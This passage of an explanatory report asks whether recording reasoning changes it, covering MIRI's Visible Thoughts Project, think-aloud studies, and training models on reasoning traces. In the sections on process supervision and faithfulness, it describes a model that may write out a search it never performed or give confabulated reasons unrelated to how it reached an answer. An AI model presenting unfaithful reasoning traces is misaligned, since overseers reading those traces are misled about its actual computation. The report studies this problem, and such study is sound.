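# Does forcing reasoning into explicit recorded steps change the reasoning that models learn to imitate?

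## What happens between a person's reasoning and a model that imitates it?

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many now write out reasoning steps before they give an answer. Developers can teach a model to do this by training it on traces, which are written or transcribed records of the steps a person or model took towards an answer. When the trace comes from a person, recording it may change how they think, or their account may not match what they thought. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, mostly without considering AI.

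### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, tried to have people write a large collection of reasoning traces from scratch for its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI (2021) hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" could make them more understandable and perhaps more capable, though greater capability was not the aim.

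The thoughts were to accompany a text adventure, a game in which a dungeon master invents and describes a world and a player types what the hero does next. AI programs already ran such games in 2021, with modest success, but nobody could tell how they produced the next line of the story. MIRI asked human authors to write whole games, which it called runs, and to record the dungeon master's thinking alongside the story. It planned to retrain a large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, on these annotated runs.

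Each run was to have up to a thousand steps. In MIRI's guide for authors, a step has six parts: thoughts before the prompt; the prompt, which the player reads; thoughts after the prompt; the player's action; thoughts about the action; and an outcome that works the action into the story. Thoughts make up most of the text, with about 250 words per step compared with about 50 for the prompt. Authors also had to label each thought by type. "Watsonian" thoughts, named after Sherlock Holmes's companion, are reasoning within the fictional world, and "Doylist" thoughts, named after Holmes's creator, are about the story as a story. In MIRI's sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout on the way into breakfast. The thoughts before the prompt establish that a fire mage named Morven has just found a zombie, and that the student's roommate, Lior, recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about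 the zombie. In the prompt that follows, Lior hopes that nobody is about to set the academy on fire.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs that met its standard, and another $1 million to anyone who could scale the work up to 100 more. It estimated that each run would be 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months.

Under the training plan, one mode of the model would predict the next thought from the story so far, and another would predict the next prompt from the story plus that thought. MIRI wanted the thoughts to help construct the story rather than explain it afterwards. To test this, it proposed changing a thought and checking whether a different but sensible story followed. It left open how the model would arrive at the thoughts.

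The project closed in 2024. Its web page gives the date as 31 May 2023, but the year is almost certainly a misprint, since the same page says MIRI suspended the recruitment of new writers on 12 October 2023. The original announcement dates the closure notice 31 May 2024, and MIRI's *may 2024 newsletter* (2024) reports the shutdown as news. According to the newsletter, MIRI had hoped to get a new type of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened, and machine learning had meanwhile moved on. The newsletter reported no result on the hypothesis itself.

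### From thinking to a record

An author working on a scene would normally think it through silently, but for the project she writes her thoughts down as she thinks. MIRI keeps the records that satisfy it, and a model trains on those and then writes its own thoughts for a new story. Something can go wrong at each step from silent reasoning to reasoning while recording, to the written record, to the filtered dataset, to the trained model, and to the model's own trace.

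Having to report one's thinking can change the thinking itself, an effect called reactivity. For example, an author who must write a paragraph of reasons for every plot twist may choose a twist she can justify instead of following a hunch. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, count even slower thinking as reactivity, though they regard slowing as seldom consequential. They worry much more about changes in the process that may alter its outcome. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected people's private notes on their conversations with chatbots. They suggest that people who know a note is due might adopt clearer intentions because these are easier to put into words. The researchers therefore treat the notes as "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred".

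Verbal overshadowing is a narrower idea, in which people do worse at a task while, or after, putting into words something that is hard to verbalise. For example, a witness might describe a face and then fail to pick it out of a line-up, when they could have recognised it without describing it first.

Even when recording doesn't change a person's thinking, the record may not match it. Psychologists call the degree of match veridicality. Omission lowers veridicality by leaving out thoughts that occurred. In an apparent example from MIRI's guide, the dungeon master decides in the recorded thoughts that a magical creature will appear, and the prompt makes it a centaur, but no thought explains that choice. Under the guide's rules, authors need not justify every detail. Fabrication, which is the addition of thoughts that never occurred, also lowers veridicality. For example, an author might add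 a line of planning because she expects the reviewer to look for one. Software can add false material too. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to screen out stock phrases such as "Thank you", which their transcription program tends to produce from silence. Russo and colleagues consider fabrication usually more serious than omission because the invented material enters the analysis as if it were genuine.

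A fabricated reason can be sincere. In confabulation, a person believes the reason they give, but it did not produce their choice or judgement. Suppose the author chose a centaur because she had seen one on a book cover that morning. She has forgotten the cover, and writes that she picked a centaur because the forest needed a guardian. She believes this, and a reader could not tell from the text that it was not the real reason.

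A good result on reactivity (whether recording changes the thinking) does not establish veridicality (whether the record matches the thinking), or vice versa. A record can match the thinking perfectly and still describe thinking that would not have happened without the recording.

### Four kinds of human record

How exposed a record is to these failures depends a good deal on what the person was asked to produce.

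In a think-aloud, people say whatever comes to mind while they do a task, without being asked to explain or justify it. Wurgaft and colleagues asked 640 people to try to say everything that went through their minds while playing the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A voice detector checked every 20 seconds and prompted anyone who had gone quiet. The rule against explaining goes back to the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who held that people in a proper protocol should report their thoughts but not their theories about them.

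A worked solution, like those in textbooks, gives the steps that lead from the problem to the answer. A player asked to make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 5 might try half a dozen combinations before noticing that 5 + 3 − 2 makes 6, and that 6 × 4 makes 24. The think-aloud would include the failed attempts, while the worked solution would be one line. Its writer deliberately omits the failed attempts in order to teach or convince someone, which makes it a better solution but a poor record of how anyone found the answer.

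Reasons written afterwards are directed reports, which people make when asked for particular content such as reasons, strategies or explanations. They are also retrospective reports, made after the thinking they describe. A report can have either feature without the other. Russo and colleagues had people solve problems in silence, then watch a replay of their own eye movements and explain why they had looked where they did. The researchers themselves called the wording of that instruction improper because it invites people to theorise about themselves. *ThoughtTrace* contains the same kind of record at a larger scale, with 10,174 notes from 1,058 people on why they sent a message to a chatbot or how they reacted to its reply. Participants could write a note at any point, even after the task's time limit, and the tutorial warned them that the researchers would evaluate the quality of what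 they wrote.

In decomposed deliberation, a procedure splits a question into smaller ones, which people answer separately before combining the answers. To forecast whether a bridge will open on time, for example, they might answer questions about the permits, the funding and the contractor. Recording the reasoning in these steps is supposed to change it, so even an exact trace of what the participants did may provide little evidence of how any of them would have judged the whole question at once.

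MIRI's runs partly fit more than one of these categories. They resemble a think-aloud because the thoughts come before the passage they lead to, but they are also directed reports because the author has to sort the thoughts by type, keep to a format and satisfy a reviewer.

### From a record to a model

Before training, someone chooses which records to keep, and this selection can mislead even when every record is accurate. Wurgaft and colleagues collected 6,400 trials and analysed 4,947. Most of the excluded trials had recordings with no relevant content, so people who solve such puzzles in silence are probably scarce in the remaining data. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes 1,365 think-aloud transcripts, of which the researchers dropped only 19, for being nearly empty or not in English. MIRI's selection relied on personal judgment, since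 only its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, or his delegates decided which runs were good enough.

The model then has to learn from what is left. A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning steps it writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained these steps by prompting, either asking for them or showing a few examples along with the question. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the field then moved on to training models on such steps, partly because prompting gave unstable results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the "reasoning systems" that have since appeared, which use extra computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer.

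Training adjusts a model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, until its output scores better on some measure. In imitation training, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning, the measure is how probable the model makes a set of example texts. Each example here consists of a question, a trace and an answer. At every point in the trace, training adjusts the weights to make the piece of text that actually follows more likely. It doesn't check whether the writer of a trace thought those steps, and if writers never mention hunches, the traces contain none for the model to imitate. Yu and colleagues write that long traces compel a model to capture genuine problem-solving rather than surface correlations. Perhaps they often do, but that is a claim about the result of training, and the measure covers only the probability of the text.

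*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a now common arrangement in which a large reasoning model, rather than a person, writes the reasoning traces and smaller models imitate them. Human reasoning enters this process earlier, through the text the large model learned from.

Reinforcement learning does not need a trace to copy. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. For many reasoning tasks, a program can check the outcome, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such checks to train its model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power as the key, rather than large-scale human annotation. In practice, developers often alternate reinforcement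 learning with imitation training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, recounts that a first version, which learned from automatic rewards alone, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. For the full version, DeepSeek added rounds of imitation training. In one of them, the model generated many candidate answers and then trained on the best, so the text it imitated was again selected, this time from its own writing.

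Outcome supervision judges only a model's final answer, while process supervision rewards or corrects each step of a trace. Suppose a model works on the puzzle above and writes that 5 + 3 = 9, that 9 − 2 = 6, and that 6 × 4 = 24. The two errors cancel out, so outcome supervision would give full marks, while process supervision would mark down the first two steps. But process supervision needs a person or another model to judge every step, and that judge can only reward steps it can follow. Process supervision therefore tends to favour legibility, which is how easily a person can follow and check a trace.

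A legible trace may still reveal little about how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the extent to which a model's trace shows the computation that produced its answer, and it is the counterpart of veridicality in people. If the 2, 3, 4, 5 puzzle was in a model's training data, the model may already have the solution and still write out a search, including dead ends. Researchers can test for this by altering a trace and seeing whether the answer changes, much as MIRI planned to do with its stories.

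The human failures and the model's can also combine. If the author's sincere but mistaken explanation about a guardian of the forest goes into the training data, a model may learn to give reasons of that sort. It may then give one for a centaur that its computation produced on quite different grounds, and that reason would describe neither the author's thinking nor the model's.

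## Does thinking aloud change how people reason?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. Behaviourists dismissed such reports as introspection, which might suggest an idea but could never confirm one. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) pointed out that the same psychologists treated a spoken "yes" or a spoken answer as hard data. They thought the field needed a theory of how people produce verbal reports, and they proposed one that predicts when talking changes a person's thinking and when it doesn't.

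### Three levels of verbalisation

In the model, short-term memory holds the handful of items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to at the moment. People can report an item directly while it is there. After that they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, if it was stored there. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might hold the 7, the 45, a carried 3, the partial product 315 and eventually 765, and could say each of these aloud as it came up. Someone adding 3 and 4 simply recalls 7 and has no intermediate step to report. With long practice, the steps of harder tasks also stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert works faster and has less to report.

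Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports by how much work a person does between attending to something and saying it. At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers, such as a 3 carried in arithmetic, and the person only has to voice it. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as an image, and the person has to put it into words. At Level 3, the person has to select among thoughts or produce new ones. A driver who must call out every hazard has to keep checking whether each thing on the road counts as one. A person who must give reasons for each move often has to work them out on the spot, because the task didn't require them.

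According to the model, Level 1 reports neither change a person's thinking nor slow it down. Level 2 reports take time, and people may leave gaps in them when the task gets demanding, but the thinking should follow the same course. Level 3 reports can change that course, because a reason the person has just worked out enters short-term memory and the next step may build on it. The standard think-aloud instruction therefore includes a rule against explaining, which is meant to keep reports at Levels 1 and 2.

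People easily drift into explaining anyway, since they are used to having a listener. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) recommend warming up with problems such as 24 times 36. A good protocol for that problem consists of scraps like "carry the 2" and "one forty four", which the speaker rarely goes back to correct. Someone explaining has to unpack each thought, make clear what it refers to, and check that the listener can follow. Ericsson and Simon argue that these demands push people towards more orderly and rigorous strategies, which are easier to communicate. Most people who write traces for others to read face the same demands, including MIRI's authors, whose work is reviewed.

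### Having to give reasons

Gagné and Smith tested the effect of asking for reasons in a 1962 experiment that Ericsson and Simon review. Participants solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time and never a larger disc onto a smaller one. Some had to state a reason for every move while they practised with two to five discs. They solved these puzzles in fewer moves than the others, and then solved a six-disc puzzle in far fewer moves and much less time.

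In a 1971 follow-up, Wilder and Harvey told some people to state their reasons aloud and others to state them silently to themselves. Both groups did equally well and needed fewer moves than people given no such instruction, so the benefit didn't come from speaking. It is less clear how looking for reasons affected their thinking. Ericsson and Simon note that people may simply have tried out moves in their heads that they would otherwise have made on the board, where the experimenter could count them.

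In a related phenomenon, which educational psychologists call the self-explanation effect, students learn more when they explain material to themselves. Lombrozo (2024) recounts in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* that good students were first observed to spend more time than poor ones explaining texts and worked examples to themselves. In later experiments, students who were prompted to explain learned more than students who were not, so the effect does not merely reflect able students explaining more. The gains were largest on problems that went beyond the material they had studied.

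According to Lombrozo, explaining can be corrective, as when people who think they know how a zip works try to explain it and find that they don't. It can also be generative. People who explain while learning new categories are more likely than others to form abstract representations and find broad patterns in the examples.

Teachers will welcome both effects, but they make it harder to record ordinary reasoning. Students who have to explain themselves look for general patterns that they might otherwise have missed, so the record may accurately describe reasoning that is better than it would have been had they not explained it.

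### Plain thinking aloud

When people think aloud without being asked for reasons, most experiments find roughly what the model predicts. In a 1973 study by Karpf, people had to work out which feature, such as size, colour or border shape, separated the right letter from the wrong one in a series of pairs. The 40 who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. The results of Ericsson's own early experiment with a sliding-tile puzzle fit the prediction less well. On the first several puzzles, people who thought aloud made more moves on average than those who didn't, which may have been because the silent group planned further ahead. But the people who thought aloud also told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group pressed keys, so thinking aloud may not have caused the difference.

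*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which could not be distinguished from zero. Performance improved when researchers directed people to explain themselves. Both kinds of report made people take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but he and Simon had published their prediction of this difference in performance three decades earlier.

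A correlation of −.03 is small. If about half of all attempts at a problem succeed, it corresponds to success rates of roughly 48.5% for people who think aloud and 51.5% for people who don't.

Thinking aloud also seems to disturb idle thought very little. Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the black box*, had 111 students spend 15 minutes voicing whatever came to mind and another 15 minutes thinking silently, with no task in either. The students then rated 21 qualities of their thoughts and 18 possible topics. The sessions differed on only three qualities (private thoughts, the mind going blank, and how difficult the session was) and one topic (partners, love and sex). In a second study with 102 people, talking made no difference to how often people changed topic or to the mental load they reported. These findings rely on people's own ratings of their silent thoughts, which nobody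 can record directly.

The exceptions are mostly what one would expect when someone might be listening. Ericsson and Simon observe that people hold back many thoughts in company, and that doctors who voiced every diagnosis they were considering would often frighten their patients. Such holding back would rarely show up in a study of puzzle-solving, but it could matter a great deal for a dataset of moral or personal reasoning.

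### Effects that cancel out

Fox, Ericsson and Best's average effect covers the tasks psychologists happened to study. It could be near zero because thinking aloud makes no difference on any of them, or because it helps on some and hurts on others.

Russo and colleagues found the second pattern in a single experiment. They gave 24 students four tasks. According to Ericsson and Simon's criteria, thinking aloud should have been safe during two of them: solving five-letter anagrams and choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff. It looked riskier during the other two. Adding three three-digit numbers mentally strains short-term memory, and thinking aloud during Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of figures, requires them to put pictures into words.

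Thinking aloud lowered accuracy in addition by 14 percentage points and raised it in the gambles by 20. It did not significantly change accuracy on the anagrams or Raven's matrices. People took longer on all four tasks, by 7% on addition and Raven's, 22% on the gambles and 44% on the anagrams. The theory had given good reason to expect problems with addition and had also suggested a risk for Raven's, but it gave no reason to expect a change in the gambles. Russo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between talking and silence across all four tasks together.

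Russo and colleagues suggest four ways thinking aloud might help or hinder people choosing between gambles, all of which they call speculative. One of their examples offers a .32 chance of winning $6.90 or a .54 chance of winning $4.30. The expected payoffs are close, at about $2.21 and $2.32, so finding the better gamble takes tedious multiplication. People who know that others will hear their mistakes may stop taking short cuts. But talking may also compete with the effort of holding partial sums in mind. The other two possible influences are hearing one's own intermediate results and having more opportunity to reflect on one's method.

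The size of these effects is also uncertain. Each comparison is between six people who talked and six who didn't. Although each person did 45 test problems, one or two people who were unusually good at calculating could change the result a lot. But Russo and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt the earlier, reassuring studies. Of the seven that had tested reactivity most rigorously, four found at least a weak form of it, mainly slowing. They also worried that experimenters tend not to publish their results when they find that talking changes them.

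Asking for a report only after the task does not avoid the problem. Retrospective reports are prone to forgetting and fabrication, and people who know a report is coming may approach the task differently. In the same experiment, some groups that solved problems silently and reported afterwards also differed in accuracy from people who gave no report.

Thinking aloud has impaired performance even on a task that seems easy to put into words. Most earlier reports of harm involved faces or insight problems, where much of the thinking is hard to express. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, instead used simple line graphs, which stay in view and place little load on memory. Sixty students, in four groups of 15, each interpreted six graphs with no time limit. Students who studied a graph silently and then said what it showed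 interpreted more graphs correctly than students who thought aloud. A third group thought aloud alone, to test whether the experimenter's presence explained the difference. A fourth thought aloud and then gave a summary, to test whether preparing a final account had helped the silent group. Both scored closer to the ordinary think-aloud group than to the silent one. Ali and Peebles say that this definitively demonstrates reactivity. That is a strong claim for groups of 15, but the controls do weaken the two obvious alternative explanations.

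The effect of thinking aloud can vary between people as well as tasks. A review by Double and Birney (2019), *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describes a 2010 study in which older adults gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud. Younger adults showed no benefit, and neither did the older group on three other tasks. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this when they tested it.

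### Rating one's own confidence

An even smaller request, asking people to rate their confidence in each answer, can have opposite effects on different people. Psychologists often use these ratings to measure how well people monitor their own performance. In one of Double and Birney's experiments, older adults worked through Raven's matrices with or without giving ratings. Giving ratings improved the scores of people who had started out confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who had not, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability. In an even mix of confident and unconfident people, the average effect could be near zero even though the ratings affected almost everyone.

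The wording of the question seems to cause much of this. In a later experiment, people rated their confidence about whether two squares were the same colour, which was irrelevant to the reasoning task, and their scores on the task shifted in the same way. The shift disappeared when the irrelevant rating did not contain the word "confident", and in a further experiment, replacing that word with "likely" weakened the shift. Double and Birney tentatively suggest that the word draws attention to what people already believe about their abilities. In another of their studies, people who had given ratings throughout a task were worse at judging their performance afterwards. Other researchers have found that confidence ratings have no effect on general-knowledge questions, so the finding may be specific to abstract reasoning.

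A similar effect occurs in memory research, where participants often estimate how likely they are to remember a pair of words. According to a meta-analysis in the same review, making these estimates slightly improves later recall of related pairs and has no average effect on unrelated ones. One proposed explanation is that people make the estimate by thinking about how the words are related, which also helps them remember the pair.

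Each of these questions can draw people's attention to something they would otherwise have ignored, even though none asks for an explanation. A trace format that requires a confidence score after every step might have the same effect on the people who fill it in.

### The Game of 24

The largest recent test comes from the study by Wurgaft and colleagues, in which 640 people thought aloud while working on puzzles and another 60 worked without being asked to talk. Each person got ten puzzles, with up to three minutes for each.

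The silent players solved 53% of their puzzles, compared with 49% for the people who thought aloud on the same puzzles. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if talking made no difference (p = .067). There was stronger evidence that talking slowed people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1 (p = .008). The slowing alone might explain the lower success rate, because anyone who ran slightly over the time limit would count as having failed.

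Wurgaft and colleagues also looked for signs that talking had changed the method people used. If it made players try every combination in turn instead of making quick guesses at factors of 24, puzzles with an obvious pair of factors should lose some of their advantage, and the order of difficulty should change. The researchers therefore correlated success rates on each puzzle between groups. The correlation was .79 between people who thought aloud and silent players, which was not significantly different from the .83 between random subsets of the people who thought aloud. So the puzzles that were hard for one group were generally hard for the other. This is some evidence that talking did not change the method, but the comparison covered only 30 puzzles and would miss a change that left their relative difficulty the same.

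The test was also less powerful than it looks from the numbers. The silent players saw only three of the study's twenty sets of puzzles, and 32 people in the think-aloud group worked on each set. The comparison on identical puzzles therefore involved 96 people thinking aloud, before any exclusions, and 60 silent players.

Another difficulty is that Wurgaft and colleagues dropped 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded trials because the person had said nothing relevant to the puzzle, a filter they could not apply to the silent group. In some of the dropped trials, the person may have seen the answer at once and typed it in, and leaving these out makes thinking aloud look slower and less successful than it was. In others, the person may have lost interest, and leaving these out has the opposite effect. Without knowing how many trials of each kind there were, it is hard to say whether the 49% is too high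 or too low.

A power calculation shows how many trials the comparison would have needed. Suppose that thinking aloud really does lower the success rate from 53% to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.04² ≈ 2,445

independent trials. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much solved-or-unsolved results vary, and 0.04 is the gap itself. The silent players supplied about 600 trials. With 600 in each group, the chance of detecting a four-point gap is only about 28%, and the gap would have to be about eight points for the chance to reach 80%.

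The true number of trials needed could be higher or lower. Ten trials by one person are not independent, since a good player tends to solve many of them. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, each group would need about 4,650 trials, or 465 people. But both groups worked on the same puzzles, and an analysis that accounts for each puzzle's difficulty can require fewer trials.

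A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that talking has no effect. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* (2025) compares two groups of trainee teachers, only one of which thought aloud. On the questions both groups answered, they scored 54.4% and 58.5%. The difference was not significant, and the researchers concluded that thinking aloud had not affected performance. Yet the gap is about as large as the one in the Game of 24, and it corresponds to a correlation of roughly .04, close in size to the −.03 in the meta-analysis. It is quite possible, then, that thinking aloud slightly reduces accuracy on tasks like these.

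Researchers who want fuller records may also have to disturb people more. Russo and colleagues advise keeping reminders to talk, like those in the Game of 24 study, to a minimum, because using them puts a complete record ahead of undisturbed thinking. Even with reminders, people leave things out. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they worked out the rules of video games that came with no instructions. The researchers asked players to prioritize detailed talk over speed and showed an on-screen reminder after a period of silence. Some players still responded to a discovery with only an interjection, and the researchers had to infer from the next few moves what the player had understood.

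### What the words add to behaviour

Psychologists put up with these problems because they often can't tell from behaviour alone how someone reached a decision. Two people may pick the same gamble, one by weighing the payoffs and the other by avoiding any risk of a loss.

What people say while thinking aloud does carry extra information about their choices. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, collected 44,038 risky choices, each with a transcript of the person thinking aloud. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. Part of that advantage may arise simply because people who talk through a gamble often mention which option they are about to take.

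A smaller study, *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), avoids this difficulty. In it, 72 people each made 19 choices while thinking aloud, and a language model wrote short programs, each a theory of how one person turns odds and payoffs into a choice. For each person, the researchers held back ten choices, then had the model run ten searches using the other nine alone and ten using those nine together with the transcripts. They scored the programs on the held-back choices, so nobody could give an answer away by announcing it, and kept the best program of each kind.

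With the transcripts, the best program scored better for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was significant (p = .001). For 69.4% of people, the best program with transcripts belonged to a different family from the best one without them. The most distinctive shift was away from programs that calculate a value for each option and compare the two directly, more than half of which were replaced by programs that first transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option.

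Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that transcripts can identify mechanisms that choices alone cannot. The better predictions support this view. The change of family is harder to interpret, because a language model that writes programs may arrive at a different family on each run, even with the same data. The researchers don't report how often two searches based on choices alone disagreed. The transcripts also did not improve the score for about 40% of people.

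The study also leaves open whether talking changed the way these people chose. All 72 thought aloud, so even the programs based only on choices describe people who were talking. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, talking seemed to make people work out gambles more carefully. Something similar may have happened here, and the transcripts would then accurately describe a way of choosing that the instruction to talk had encouraged. Researchers could test this by giving the same gambles to a silent group and checking whether programs built from the talkers' words predict its choices equally well.

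## When does putting thoughts into words make people perform worse?

People can put the moves of a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi into words much more easily than they can describe a face. Most people could pick out a former neighbour in a crowd, but few could describe her well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported the first evidence that describing a face can make people worse at recognising it. This effect is called verbal overshadowing, and researchers have since looked for it in problem-solving, taste and judgement.

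### Describing a bank robber

In Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's first experiment, people watched a video of a staged bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked for the robber in a line-up of eight photographs. The people who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out. The difference was 22 points in a later experiment, in which people wrote the description straight after the video and then waited ten minutes before the line-up.

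Both experiments were small, and other studies tended to find weaker effects. A 2001 meta-analysis found an average effect of about 12%. In 2012, a critic pointed out that the published studies had more significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that some null results went unpublished.

In *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014), teams from ten countries measured the effect using Schooler's original video and photographs and a single protocol, which he had helped to write. The protocol was meant to copy the first experiment, but it mistakenly put the 20-minute break after the description instead of before it. Everyone, including Schooler, missed the mistake until one laboratory noticed it. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers arranged a second round with the correct order, so the two rounds together provided a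 large test of timing.

| | Description straight after the video | Description just before the line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tasks | Video, description, 20-minute crossword, line-up | Video, 20-minute crossword, description, line-up |
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Drop in correct identifications | 4.0 points | 16.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.9 to 7.2 points | 12.1 to 20.5 points |
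| Drop in the closest 1990 experiment | 22 points | 25 points |

All 22 laboratories found a difference in the same direction when people described the robber just before the line-up. When people described him straight after the video, every laboratory's confidence interval included zero, so anyone who only counted the laboratories with a clear result would have concluded that there was no effect. The small drop became visible only when the researchers pooled the data.

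It is not clear why the timing matters so much, because changing the order of the tasks changed two delays at once. In the more harmful version, people gave their description 20 minutes after forming the memory and saw the line-up immediately afterwards. If the short gap before the line-up causes the harm, few real witnesses are at risk, since they seldom see a line-up immediately after describing a suspect. But most are at risk if the harm comes from describing an older memory.

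In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) took the replication as proof that verbal overshadowing is real, but acknowledged that the effect had shrunk since 1990. In several lines of his own research, strong early results had become harder to obtain later, and he wondered whether some unknown mechanism was involved. Small studies give imprecise estimates, and researchers are more likely to follow up the high ones, which seems sufficient to explain the pattern. The 1990 experiment that found a 22-point drop had a confidence interval of about 1 to 44 points.

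### Problems that need a new approach

Recognising a robber involves little reasoning, but in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) asked whether putting their thoughts into words also makes people worse at solving problems. They focused on insight problems, which people know enough to solve but get stuck on because the obvious approach is wrong. In one, a dealer sees a bronze coin marked 544 B.C. and knows it is a fake. A solver may think about the metal or the design for some time before realising that nobody in 544 B.C. could have known when Christ would be born. The answer tends to come suddenly, and people often can't say what led them to it.

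In the first experiment, students had six minutes for each of six insight problems. Two minutes into each one, the experimenters interrupted them for a minute and a half. Some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, including their strategies and failed solutions, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group solved 45.8%.

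Schooler and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra group that worked without interruption, to test whether the crossword had helped by giving people a rest from a bad idea. The uninterrupted group solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for the writers, so the crossword had not helped and the writing had done harm. On one problem, a few of the writers had written the correct solution in their notes without recognising it.

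Some of the harm seems to have occurred before the students started writing. They knew the procedure in advance, and in the first experiment the writers were already 6.4 points behind when the interruption began; the final gap was 10.2. The early gap was not significant by itself, but Schooler and colleagues think people who expect to report their strategies probably begin putting them into words silently.

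Writing down one's strategies is a directed report, and Ericsson and Simon had warned that such reports can change a person's thinking. In the other two experiments, participants therefore simply thought aloud, with a reminder after 15 seconds of silence. Schooler and colleagues compared the three insight problems on which writing had done the most harm with three problems of similar difficulty that people can solve by working through the logic step by step. In both experiments, talking hurt performance on the insight problems and made little difference on the stepwise ones. In the last experiment, it lowered performance by 35 percentage points on the insight problems and by less than 2 on the stepwise ones.

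These problems had shown the strongest effects before, so 35 points is probably too high an estimate for insight problems in general. The contrast with stepwise problems is more informative than the exact figure, because if talking merely used up attention or made people nervous, it should have hurt performance on equally hard stepwise problems about as much.

### A hint that made things worse

Schooler and colleagues also considered a social explanation. People who have told an experimenter their approach may be embarrassed to abandon it, and insight problems are the ones that require a change of approach. In the last experiment, the experimenters therefore gave half of the students a hint. They explained that some of the problems required a new perspective, worked through an example, and advised the students to try something else if they felt stuck. They repeated the advice two minutes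 into each problem.

Among students who received the hint, those who talked still did 22 points worse on insight problems than those who stayed silent. This is evidence against embarrassment as the cause, because permission to change course should then have removed much of the harm. The students who talked also did 29 points worse on the stepwise problems, where talking had been harmless without the hint.

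Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made students treat ordinary problems as possible trick questions. Students may have searched their memories for something they had missed instead of carrying on with the obvious steps, and talking may have disrupted this search. The hint made almost no difference to the silent students, which fits the idea that searching did little harm unless people had to talk at the same time.

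On this account, the risk depends on how someone approaches a problem as well as on the problem itself. Two people could write out their reasoning on the same logic puzzle, and only the one who suspected a catch would do worse because of it. That would make the effect hard to predict from the task alone. However, Schooler and colleagues had not predicted this result, which comes from groups of about 20 students who each attempted three problems of each kind.

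### Two theories of insight

The experiments on talking matter to psychologists because they bear on a long dispute about how people solve a problem after getting stuck. People can get stuck, for example, on the riddle about a father and son in a car crash. The father dies, and at the hospital the doctor looks at the boy and cries, "This child is my son!" People who assume the doctor is a man may struggle for some time before they realise that she is the boy's mother.

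According to the special-process theory, the decisive step in solving an insight problem happens outside awareness. While the solver consciously considers stepfathers and mistaken identities, activation spreads through memory to related ideas, until the thought that doctors can be mothers becomes strong enough to notice. Talking keeps the solver's attention on ideas that are easy to report, which prevents the solver from noticing weaker ones. The theory therefore predicts that thinking aloud will harm performance on insight problems but not on stepwise problems.

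Older studies offer some evidence for hidden work of this kind. In the 1930s, the psychologist Helen Durkin asked people to think aloud while solving insight problems and noticed that they usually went quiet just before the answer came. In a 1987 study by Metcalfe and Wiebe, people could tell when they were close to solving an ordinary analytic problem, but had little idea how close they were to an insight. If Durkin was right, a think-aloud record of an insight problem may be missing the most important step even when talking doesn't hurt performance.

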